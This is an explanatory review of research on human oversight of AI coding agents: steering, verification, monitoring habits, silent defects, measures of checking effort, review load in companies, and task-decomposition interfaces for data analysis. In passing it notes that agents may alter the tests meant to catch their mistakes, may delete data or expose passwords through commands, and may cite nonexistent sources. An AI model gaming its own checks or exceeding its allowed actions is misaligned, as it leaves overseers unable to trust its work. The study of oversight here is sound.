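# Checking and steering AI-written code: what studies show about task decomposition, visual feedback and verification effort

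## What a person does when overseeing code written by an AI

Many programmers now have an AI system write their code, while they say what they want and check whether they got it. The AI takes a request in ordinary language and returns a program. Newer systems also open files, run the program and fix it when it crashes. The result usually runs, but it may not do what the person intended, so someone has to check it and redirect the AI when it has gone wrong. People who don't program for a living have to do the same when they ask a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet, since the chatbot may write and run code to do it.

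An example can illustrate the basic terms. A gym wants a program that takes each room's class bookings for the day and merges any that overlap into a single block.

- Steering is what a user does to guide an AI from its present output towards the wanted one. The gym's programmer replies, "You merged bookings from different rooms; keep the rooms apart."
- Verification is what a user does to understand the AI's output and decide whether it is correct. The programmer types in a few bookings and looks at what comes out.
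- A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats this with little human input. Given the gym's request, it finds the booking code, changes four files and runs the program until it stops crashing.
- Task decomposition means splitting a programming task into parts that a person can read, change and check separately, such as sorting the bookings, merging them and printing the timetable.
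- An intermediate result is a value, table or picture that a program produces partway through its run, like the sorted list before any merging.
- A checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops and asks the user to confirm its work so far. The agent shows the sorted list and waits for a yes.
- A test is a piece of code that runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 should come out as one block, 9 to 12.
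- A diff is a display of the lines that a change added or removed, so that a reviewer sees the two lines that differ and can skip the other three hundred.

The definitions of steering and verification used here, which describe what a person does, follow *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024). *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar words to the agent. It defines an agent as steerable to the extent that its behaviour changes as the user intended after an intervention, and its work as verifiable to the extent that people's judgements of it are correct. The difference matters when reading results because a person can do a lot of verification on output that is barely verifiable in this sense.

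### From single suggestions to agents

The AI coding tools programmers used in 2022 worked inside the text editor. The August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot waited for the programmer to pause, then displayed a suggestion at the cursor, anything from a line to a whole function. The programmer pressed a key to accept it, kept typing to reject it, or looked through at most three alternatives. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers working this way and had them label what they were doing in each stretch of the recording. Everything the tool wrote appeared on screen before it entered the file, usually in pieces small enough to read. Programmers still sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to come back to it. This was common enough to get its own label in the taxonomy, "deferring thought for later".

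When a person describes a whole task in chat, they can typically steer the AI only after it has generated an entire solution, as Kazemitabaar and colleagues point out. A programmer who accepts suggestions one at a time still decides the order and structure of the work, but in chat the model makes those choices, unseen by the person. Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data with a version of ChatGPT that could run code, and 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption the AI had made. One participant wanted each row of a table to be assigned to every category it fitted, but the AI had assumed one category per row, and the participant could correct this only after the code had been generated.

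Agents also run the program, read the error and try again. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with an agent by giving 20 students the same type of task with each tool. The students used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent. With the agent, task correctness rose by 35% on average and the students spent about half as much time. They also said that their understanding of what the agent produced could be better. This is to be expected, since the failed attempts, commands and individual edits happen out of view unless the person looks for them.

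The diff doesn't show everything an agent does. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without changing the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and only 20% reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

The amount of code has grown as well. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports one developer's account of a week's output rising from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to recording. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. These developers are early adopters working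 in public, so the share may differ elsewhere.

Programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago, when compilers began to generate it, and software kept working. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* treats FORTRAN, an early programming language that replaced much hand-written machine code with automatic translation, as a useful precedent for AI-written code, but adds that coding agents differ from compilers. A compiler translates a program whose meaning the programmer has already fixed, whereas a coding agent has to guess at whatever the request left open. The agent also works on live files and systems that change as it goes, and it may alter the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

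### Four forms of oversight work

Until recently, discussion of how developers oversee AI-written code was mostly theoretical. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each. All used agents at least weekly in their jobs, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, without offering a definition of oversight, and sorted the answers into four forms of work.

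Developers exercise control in advance, before handing over a task, through the agent's settings, lists of things it may never delete, and a file of standing instructions that it reads when it opens the project. One developer called that file the most important asset. Another mostly kept the default settings. Several felt that they had little real control over how the agent worked, partly, according to Dhanorkar and colleagues, because they relied on one-off prompts where standing instructions would have been more effective.

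In co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach to a task before the agent writes the code. They draft a plan, debate it and split the work into small pieces. Sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines by hand for the agent to build around. Developers do this to have less to review and repair later, and some later used the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done. Knowing how much to spell out is hard. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given only that description writes a program that goes through X, Y and T, whereas an experienced programmer would have added a setting for how long the break lasts.

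Real-time monitoring means following the agent's log or written reasoning while it works, and stopping it if it goes wrong. The developers rarely did this. Most never looked at the reasoning unprompted, and they more often noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

The developers talked about reviewing code afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They went through the diff file by file, ran tests, tried the program out or asked a second AI model to judge it. How strict they were depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. They complained that code written by somebody else is slow to read, and that they had to reread all of it after each correction because the agent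 may have changed other places too. Faced with so much reading, they skimmed and took other shortcuts.

The study was small, and 12 of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements. Most had generous budgets for AI use, so cost had little effect on their decisions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, which is a long time ago given how quickly coding agents change. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions partly shaped the sequence of before, during and after, and they initially disagreed over whether control in advance and co-planning were distinct. Because participants described their own habits from memory, the four forms give a reasonable picture of where oversight can happen, but don't show how often it works.

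The finding that developers did little monitoring needs the most careful interpretation. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which one developer put at a "few dozen seconds to a minute", and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that there was little to watch. A year later, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Agents had changed by then, but the two results may also differ less than they seem to. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers working with agents on their own projects, who alternated between monitoring and just waiting. One described reading for a bit, doing something else, then coming back and stopping the agent if something seemed badly wrong. A developer who works this way could honestly say in an interview that they don't really monitor the agent,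 but still report monitoring it in a survey.

Session logs give a rough check on this. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one prompt and the agent's response to it. At around 13 prompts a session, that comes to about one interruption every two sessions. Stopping an agent midway is a normal event, then, though far from a constant one. (The logs can't show how many people were watching and saw no reason to step in.)

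There is stronger evidence for the prominence of review. Park and colleagues also studied developers' Reddit discussions from the summer of 2026, and in their first 30 threads they marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. They had chosen threads with a lot of discussion about supervision, so the ratio is only a rough indication. Their interviews suggest one reason review is so prominent. One participant explained that a plan never captures everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and the developer can see those guesses only at review.

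### Passing a test and doing what the user meant

Tests also can't check those guesses. The program below does the gym's merging for a single room. It simplifies a task from the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) and contains the same mistake.

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
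            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The program goes through the bookings in order of start time. If a booking starts no later than the end of the previous block, it extends that block; otherwise it begins a new one. A test with bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 gives one block, 9 to 12, and passes. A test with bookings from 9 to 10 and from 13 to 14 gives two blocks and also passes.

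Now suppose yoga runs from 9 to 10 and spinning from 10 to 11. Spinning starts exactly when yoga ends, and `<=` means "less than or equal to", so the program merges them into one class from 9 to 11. The gym wanted two classes, and changing `<=` to `<` would keep them separate. Researchers call this a silent defect, an error in code that passes the checks the user sees.

The `<=` is wrong only because of what the gym meant by "overlapping", which can't be determined from the code. If the gym had wanted to know when the room is occupied, so that the cleaner can stay out, a single block from 9 to 11 would have been correct. A test can catch the mistake only if its author thought of back-to-back classes and knew which answer the gym wanted. Having the agent write more tests is unreliable, because an agent that took "overlapping" to include classes that merely touch may well write a test that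 expects one block, and that test will pass. Wang and colleagues make the general point that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether they match the intent.

In the laboratory study, 12 people received the version of this task with the silent defect. They had the written requirements and could run the program on any bookings they liked, and the instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions. One of the 12 caught the error, and the group's average confidence that the finished program met all the requirements was 4.08 out of 5. This detection rate isn't typical, because the task was the hardest of the study's six. On the easiest, 9 of 12 people found the defect. Still, the warning evidently did little for most people here. A different interface might have helped more, for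 instance one that displayed the merged timetable or had the agent ask what counts as an overlap before writing any code. Either change would also have used some of the time that people hope to save by using an agent. The question is which interface changes help people catch more errors, and how much time they take.

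## What checking costs in time and attention, and how to measure it

Comparing two interfaces for checking code requires measuring at least how many defects people catch with each and how much time and attention they spend. People's confidence and the number of tests they run are easier to measure, but both can rise without people catching more defects.

### Feeling careful, checking, and catching the defect

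Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well users think they checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking they visibly did, such as running a test or opening a file. In an experiment with a planted defect, effective oversight is whether the user found and fixed it.

Suppose the gym's programmer reads the merging code, runs three tests with bookings that overlap by an hour, and approves the program, confident that it works. Perceived oversight is high and behavioural oversight looks decent, but the programmer misses the defect because none of the tests had back-to-back classes. A colleague who glances at the printed timetable and notices that yoga and spinning appear as one class finds the defect in five seconds, but a log of the colleague's activity would contain almost nothing.

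Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One pointed out that even a long exchange can be mindless if the follow-ups are mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever didn't work. Prompt length was also a poor measure of attention, since a short prompt may come from a user who isn't thinking or from one with a simple task. Some participants skipped checks on purpose when little was at stake, which is often sensible. Others realised only later that they hadn't been paying attention, for instance when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Questionnaires will tend to miss lapses that people haven't noticed.

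Counting the defects people catch is the most direct measure, but it has gaps too. A reviewer who objects to every line will catch every defect but waste a lot of time, so researchers also need to count false alarms. Someone may also find a defect and repair it badly. The biggest practical problem is that researchers must know where the defects are. In a laboratory they know because they planted the defects, but nobody in a company has a list of the defects that got past review, so field studies use substitutes such as the share of changes that developers later undo.

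### Time on task

The simplest measure of effort is how long a person takes to finish a task. This total time includes checking but doesn't separate it from writing prompts, waiting or making repairs. The result also depends heavily on which people and tasks are in the sample, as two experiments by the research organisation METR illustrate.

In both experiments, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects in advance. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded their time. METR (2026) reports that with the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20% (Vella and Blincoe, 2026, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*). Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning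 experts a 38% saving, according to the original paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

METR started again in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI reduced the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks that the real speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. An experiment that never sees those tasks misses the largest savings. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.)

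Coding agents also made time records less reliable, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. If an agent runs for forty minutes and the developer then spends ten minutes reading its changes, the task has taken fifty minutes but perhaps only ten minutes of the developer's attention. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools and is not a sound estimate for the agents of late 2026. The mismatch between felt and measured speed seems more likely to last, because it concerns how people judge their own time.

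Total time also doesn't show when people check their work, or how much of the time goes to checking rather than other work. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people who programmed without AI checked their work often and briefly as they went. With AI they finished the earlier stages faster, which left more time for verification and debugging. Of the 16 participants who let the AI write the implementation, 11 then read the code to judge its quality and see whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

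Professionals describe a similar change. Vella and Blincoe surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code, and work shifted modestly towards verification. They mostly felt more productive, but reported that their mental effort and ability to concentrate without interruption had got worse. The METR result is a good reason not to estimate hours from these perceptions.

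### What activity logs miss

Telemetry, an automatic record of what a user does in a program, seems to avoid the problem of people misjudging how long they spend on a task. Telemetry for the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or looked at an alternative. An obvious estimate of checking time is how long a suggestion stayed on screen before the programmer accepted it.

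Mozannar and colleagues showed that this misses much of the checking. Copilot displayed its suggestions in a single colour, so a programmer might accept one just to read it with the editor's normal colour highlighting. When the tool offered one line at a time, the programmer might accept several before reading them together. In both cases the log records a quick acceptance, and the later checking looks like any other pause. Using the labels that programmers gave to 3,137 stretches of their own recordings nearly doubled the estimate of the time spent dealing with Copilot.

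The labels also contain errors, because programmers had to remember what they had been thinking and choose one label for each stretch, even if they had done two things in it. Copilot has also changed greatly since 2022. But the underlying difficulty is probably worse with agents, since many minutes can now pass between prompts. A user may spend that time following the agent's edits closely or, like one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, scrolling through YouTube.

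*When Help Hurts*, which Guangrui Fan and colleagues presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI 2026, combines several signals into an index of "verification load". The index draws on failures, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. In the experiment, 60 people worked on three Python tasks with suggestions in the editor, a chat window, structured prompting or no AI. All three AI versions used the same model, so differences between them come from the interface. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, AI help lowered workload, shortened the tasks and made the solutions more correct. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the index statistically accounted for part of the rise. The index also varied with the interface and the complexity of the task.

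This is decent evidence that AI can make each task easier and still leave people with checking that wears them down. But the index is a loose measure of checking. A pause may mean someone is deciding what to write next, and a failed run may mean the task is hard, which would be tiring anyway. A high score also doesn't mean that the checks caught anything. The tasks were short, had known answers and mostly took place in one session, so the experiment can't show whether people adapt over several weeks.

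*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026), a column that draws together eight sources, seven of them by practitioners, suggests simpler signs of strain, such as how often a user rewrites a prompt, how long they spend reviewing each piece of AI-written code, and how often they discard suggestions. These are easy to collect but just as ambiguous, because discarding an obviously bad suggestion takes hardly any effort.

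### Measuring attention

The time someone spends on a task doesn't show whether they skimmed or concentrated hard. Researchers usually measure that effort with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six ratings. The questionnaire is easy to use and has been standard for decades, but it measures only the effort that people noticed and still remember.

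Researchers can measure mental load during a task by timing people's reactions. Those who study distracted driving often use this method. People respond to a simple signal every few seconds while they do the main task. Because their attention is limited, they respond more slowly or miss the signal when the main task takes up more of it.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used both measures with 20 software engineering students. Each student wore a small motor on the shoulder or arm that vibrated every three to five seconds, and pressed a button on the thumb to respond. They read six pieces of Java code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length, they could ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, anything about the code in a browser on a second screen, and they read the other without it. The researchers varied which piece came with AI and randomised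 the order.

Students had at most four to six minutes to read each piece of code, depending on its length. They then lost access to the chatbot and answered four multiple-choice questions within two to three minutes, with the code still visible. The questions covered what the code did, how its parts fitted together, what it would output and how to change it. After the quiz, students filled in the NASA-TLX and a one-question rating of difficulty.

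Students reacted to the vibrations 11.2% more slowly overall in the tasks with AI. For a student who normally responded in half a second, that would be a delay of about 56 milliseconds. The slowdown was 12.7% during reading and 6.93% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Students also missed 7% of the vibrations in the tasks with AI, compared with 3% in the others, but their ratings of workload and difficulty didn't differ significantly.

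Typing a prompt interferes with pressing a button, and that alone could have caused the slowdown, so the researchers removed all responses from periods when a student was typing. With those responses included, the slowdown would have been 13.5%. Nobody typed prompts during the quiz, so typing can't explain the difference there either. The slowdown appeared at all three code lengths. The researchers found no sign that it depended on how long the students had used Java, though 20 people is too few to rule out a link.

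White and colleagues argue that the AI adds a second task. Students still have to understand the code, but they also have to think of questions, read long answers and compare them with the code. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on the chatbot had to work harder on the quiz because they understood the code less well. Some students stopped reading the code properly, and one "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". This explanation is plausible, but leftover tiredness from the reading phase could produce the same slowdown. White and colleagues also acknowledge that a higher load can be good if it comes from deeper engagement.

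The quiz scores were too high to help settle this. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, and about half of the attempts were perfect, which left little room for AI to help or harm. Half of the students said they never or rarely used large language models. Professionals with an AI built into their editor might find it less distracting than a separate browser window. Students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, so their ratings covered several minutes without AI, which may have blurred a difference in how the reading felt.

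The experiment's most important limit for the question of oversight is that nobody had to find a defect in AI-written code. The AI explained code that the researchers had prepared. The results give a good reason not to trust workload ratings on their own, especially as evidence that an interface makes checking easier. They don't show that checking with AI help is less effective. Slower reactions also can't be converted into minutes, so an 11.2% slowdown doesn't mean 11.2% more effort.

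Some professionals do notice the load. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one interviewee said AI hadn't eased their mental load, because they were accountable for the result and had to look through it "line by line". A student in a short experiment has no such responsibility, which may be part of why the ratings in White's study barely changed.

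### Review load in companies

Laboratory tasks last minutes and involve one person. In a company, the person who has the AI write the code is often not the one who reviews it, so time saved writing code can create more work for the reviewer. Two large studies have examined this using company records, and neither found that developers undid a larger share of changes when AI was involved.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early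 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of roughly 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came at the same time for everybody, so they can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviewers coped mainly by looking at less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

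Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious defects that the automated review missed, we would expect some sign of it in these measures. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they suggest that some of the lost review may have had little effect on quality.

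Reverts are a weak measure of quality, however. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that removing the whole change is the best fix. The gym's faulty `<=` could annoy people for months until a programmer fixed it by deleting one character, without adding to the revert count. He and colleagues add that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label more readily to safe changes, and that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

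They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is calendar time, including any time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers gave them 20% more attention. The AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review.

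In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes at a very large company. They compared review and reliability for changes in C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. AI-written changes drew 1.39 times as many comments overall as human-written ones and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are objections the author has to resolve before the change can go in. AI-written changes also failed to build about 1.3 times as often, but developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often.

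The figure of 1.92 is not adjusted for the size of the change, so it does not measure how bad AI-written code is. The median AI-written change had 89 lines, against 33 for a human-written one. A change that is 2.7 times as long gives a reviewer more to object to, so size alone might account for the extra threads. Reviewers have extra work either way, but smaller changes may be enough to fix that.

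Tran and colleagues also found that AI-written code had more of certain inefficiencies, such as copying data unnecessarily. The computing resources used by functions written mostly by AI grew faster than those used by human-written functions, ending up about 5% higher relative to the starting point. Neither review time nor the number of review rounds clearly correlated with how often such code got through. More behavioural oversight therefore didn't reliably bring more effective oversight, at least for this kind of defect.

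### When a check is worth its time

None of these studies can determine whether a programmer should spend another ten minutes checking a particular piece of code, but a simple calculation can show what the answer depends on. Let *q* be the chance that the code contains a defect, and *d* the chance that the check finds the defect if it is there. Let *L* be the minutes lost if the defect gets through, and *f* the minutes it takes to fix it now.

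Without a check, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. With one, the programmer pays for the check, pays *f* if it finds a defect, and still suffers *L* if it misses one. The check saves time on average if it takes less than

*q* × *d* × (*L* − *f*) minutes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a defect, the check would find it 40% of the time, a missed defect would take 300 minutes to deal with, and fixing it now would take 15. The check saves time on average if it takes less than 0.1 × 0.4 × 285 = 11.4 minutes. If the chance of a defect falls to 1%, the limit is 1.14 minutes.

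It can therefore be reasonable to check less as AI gets more reliable, but how much less depends heavily on the stakes. If the defect would take 3,000 minutes to deal with because it corrupts customer records, the limit at a 1% chance goes back up to about 12 minutes. The same trade-off arises when deciding how often an agent should stop and ask for confirmation.

A second check is usually worth less than the first. With the original numbers, a second look that raises *d* from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth only another 2.85 minutes. The formula leaves out false alarms, fatigue and what the programmer learns by reading the code, which may save time on the next task.

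*d* may be the hardest of the four numbers to judge. If *d* equals the laboratory study's detection rate on its easiest task, 9 out of 12, and the other numbers stay the same, the check is worth up to 21.4 minutes. At the rate for the hardest task, 1 out of 12, it is worth only 2.4 minutes. The hard case still leaves an expected loss of 27.5 minutes after the check, which is a reason to look for a different check, such as printing the timetable instead of reading the code again.

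## Splitting the task into steps the user can edit

People are more likely to find a defect when they have less to check and know what to look for. When an AI produces a finished 150-line program, the user has to infer the AI's assumptions from the code before judging whether they are right. An interface can instead split the task into steps and show the assumptions behind each step as ordinary sentences, called editable assumptions. If one is wrong, the user changes it, and the AI writes the code from the corrected version.

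Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran the main controlled test of splitting a task into editable steps. People felt more in control and found verification easier when they could edit the steps. They also missed somewhat fewer errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where chat went wrong

Kazemitabaar and colleagues first observed how 15 people who regularly analysed data used ChatGPT. Each person spent about an hour on one of four tasks, such as cleaning up a survey about food or training a model to predict heart disease. Of their 301 prompts, 106 steered the AI, 76 explored the data, 57 helped with verification and 21 asked for an explanation. Counting prompts understates how much people checked, because they most often checked by reading the code and its output, which takes no prompt.

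Participants had a lot to read. The average response had 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, the longest had 152 lines and 717 words, and a session had about 20 AI messages. Participants lost track of what the AI had assumed and wanted an undo button. Without one, they found workarounds, such as telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier data cleaning and start from scratch, as one participant did.

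Questions about the data also cluttered the conversation because they went into the same thread as the task. Kazemitabaar and colleagues concluded that an interface should separate each assumption from its code and let users edit the assumption. It should also present smaller pieces, let users intervene after each one, and put side questions somewhere else. They built two systems following these principles, Phasewise and Stepwise, which differ in how they divide the task.

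### The Nivea task in three interfaces

In one of the study's tasks, the user has a shop's product list and asks for the top five highly rated products by Nivea. The AI reliably made two mistakes: it didn't account for Nivea's several sub-brands, and it didn't clean the ratings column properly to extract the numbers.

Suppose the list includes a cream by "Nivea" rated 4.3, a shaving gel by "Nivea Men" rated 4.7, and a lip balm by "Nivea" whose rating is the text "4.6 stars". (These rows are invented, as are the details of the screens below.) The AI might write this:

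```python
nivea = products[products["brand"] == "Nivea"].copy()
nivea["rating"] = pd.to_numeric(nivea["rating"], errors="coerce")
top_five = nivea.nlargest(5, "rating")
```

The first line keeps only rows whose brand is exactly "Nivea", so the shaving gel disappears. The second converts ratings to numbers and replaces any it can't convert, including the lip balm's, with a missing value. The third line therefore ranks the lip balm below every product with a numeric rating. The program runs and displays a tidy list of Nivea products, but one of the two best is missing and the other is ranked too low.

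The baseline chat system works much like ChatGPT. It lists its assumptions and actions as bullet points, such as "Select products where the brand is Nivea", then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can read the code and inspect its variables, but can't edit the bullet points or the code. A user who notices that Nivea Men is missing has to send a follow-up prompt or change an earlier one.

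Phasewise goes through the whole task three times, in increasing detail. Its first screen lists the columns the AI considers relevant, here brand and rating, with editable assumptions under each. The user can open a column to see its statistics, including how often sample values occur. "Nivea Men" may well appear in that list, and the user can then change the assumption to "Include all brands whose name contains Nivea". Under rating, the user can add an assumption that some entries contain text. The second screen is a plan in plain language: select the products, clean the ratings, sort, return five. The user can edit the steps and tick optional ones. The AI then writes and runs all the code at once.

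Stepwise finishes one small part of the task before starting the next. After loading the data, it might propose the subgoal "Find the Nivea products", with a few assumptions and an action for each. The user edits these and asks for the code, which runs immediately. The user can then inspect a table of the selected products, where it is easier to notice that Nivea Men is missing than in a final list of five. The next subgoal might be to clean the ratings. The user checks only the assumptions and a few lines of code each time, but can't see the steps that will follow.

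Both new systems also have a side panel where users can ask about selected code, have the AI rewrite part of it, or run a query on the data. For example, a user could ask for every brand name containing "Nivea" without disturbing the main task.

### Did people catch more errors?

The experiment had 18 participants, all proficient in Python, and 14 of them used it every day. Each did two tasks with each of the three systems, for 108 attempts in total. Kazemitabaar and colleagues varied the order of the systems so that practice wouldn't favour one of them.

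The researchers took the six tasks from a benchmark written by professional data scientists and made the data messier. Before the experiment, they ran each task ten times on each system without human help, and the AI failed every time. Each task came with a prewritten opening request, so all participants faced the same two problems per task. This design allows a controlled comparison of the systems but provides little evidence of how often people need to intervene in ordinary work.

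The researchers told participants they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. When a participant declared a task finished, the experimenter compared the result with the correct answer and gave a hint if a problem remained. Each hint meant the participant had missed an error, so the number of hints is the study's best measure of effective oversight.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
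|---|---|---|---|
| Hints for missed errors | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean time on solved tasks | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

In 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared success too early, even though they were experienced, knew that the AI made mistakes, and had an experimenter waiting to check the answer. Decomposition did not eliminate the problem, since 18 of the 31 cases came from the two systems designed to make checking easier.

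It may still help. The hint counts differ in the hoped-for direction, but the *p*-value is .606, meaning that if the three systems were equally good, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 61% of the time. The unfinished tasks make the result even less clear, because someone who runs out of time may never announce a wrong answer. Adding the unfinished tasks to the hints gives 14 for chat and 12 for each of the others, though this may count some tasks twice.

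This result doesn't show that the systems are equally good either, because the study was too small to detect any but a very large difference. A rough calculation that treats each hint as an independent event gives a 95% range for Stepwise from about 75% fewer missed errors than chat to about 50% more. If the true rates were those observed, an experiment would need about 120 people to detect the difference reliably.

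The times are similarly uncertain. Tasks took almost two minutes longer on average with Phasewise than with chat, which would matter to someone who does this all day, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants were also thinking aloud, which distorts timing.

The results on participants' opinions are firmer, since eighteen people can be enough to detect a consistent change in opinion. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise (*p* = .001) and Phasewise (*p* = .004) than with chat. They also found it easier to intervene when the AI went wrong (*p* = .011 and .012, respectively). Oddly, they didn't find it significantly easier to steer the AI towards the solution they wanted, nor did they feel more successful.

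The evidence that verification felt easier is weaker. Comparing three systems in pairs gives three chances of a false positive, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of .05 by three and used .016. Comparing each new system with chat gave exactly *p* = .016, which is only just significant, since the threshold is more precisely .0167. The correction doesn't account for the questionnaire's eight questions. Under a stricter analysis, the greater sense of control would be more likely to remain significant than the easier verification.

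It's also unclear how much of either result comes from splitting the task. The chat system had no editable code or side panel, and many participants were frustrated that they couldn't fix a line of code themselves. Participants ran 82 side queries with the two new systems, about three-quarters of them to understand the data. A chat system with editable code and a side panel might have closed much of the gap in the ratings.

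Participants' comments suggest how editable assumptions might help. One said that when the chat system's assumptions couldn't be edited, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another, working on a list of Korean dramas, saw in Phasewise's column statistics that some had the genre "Unknown" and immediately corrected the assumption. The "Unknown" genre was one of two problems planted in the task. But one participant felt less need for validation in Stepwise because they had already inspected each step. Doing less validation saves time, but it's risky if the earlier inspection wasn't careful.

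Others disliked the extra structure. People felt significantly more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with chat (*p* = .008). Four participants criticised Stepwise for not showing what was coming next, and five sometimes preferred to steer by chat. Several wanted to see a result before making any decisions, because they couldn't learn enough from a plan about how the AI would calculate something. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could attempt the whole task first and then offer detailed steps for checking and correction. This seems sensible to me because it fits how people behaved and because a result often reveals which assumptions need attention.

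### What it costs to correct an early step

Suppose a Stepwise user corrects how the ratings are cleaned and only then notices that Nivea Men is missing because of a mistake in the previous step. When the user fixes that mistake, the system rewrites every later step without the correction to the ratings. The old version remains in a separate tab, but the user has to redo the correction in the new one. They also have to reread the later steps, because the AI may have written them differently this time.

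This surprised some participants. One realised after a regeneration that the system "forgot about" their previous edit. Another worried about having to reread everything after each small change. The professional developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had a similar complaint about rereading an agent's code. A third participant wanted the system to highlight the later parts that a change had made invalid and leave the rest alone.

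Some participants responded by avoiding edits to early steps. A user can instead change the final code to include Nivea Men, for instance, but this doesn't update the assumptions above the code, so the screen still shows the assumption that the brand must be exactly "Nivea". The AI also sometimes ignored an edited assumption when it wrote the code. Users therefore still need to check what the program does, even after reading the assumptions.

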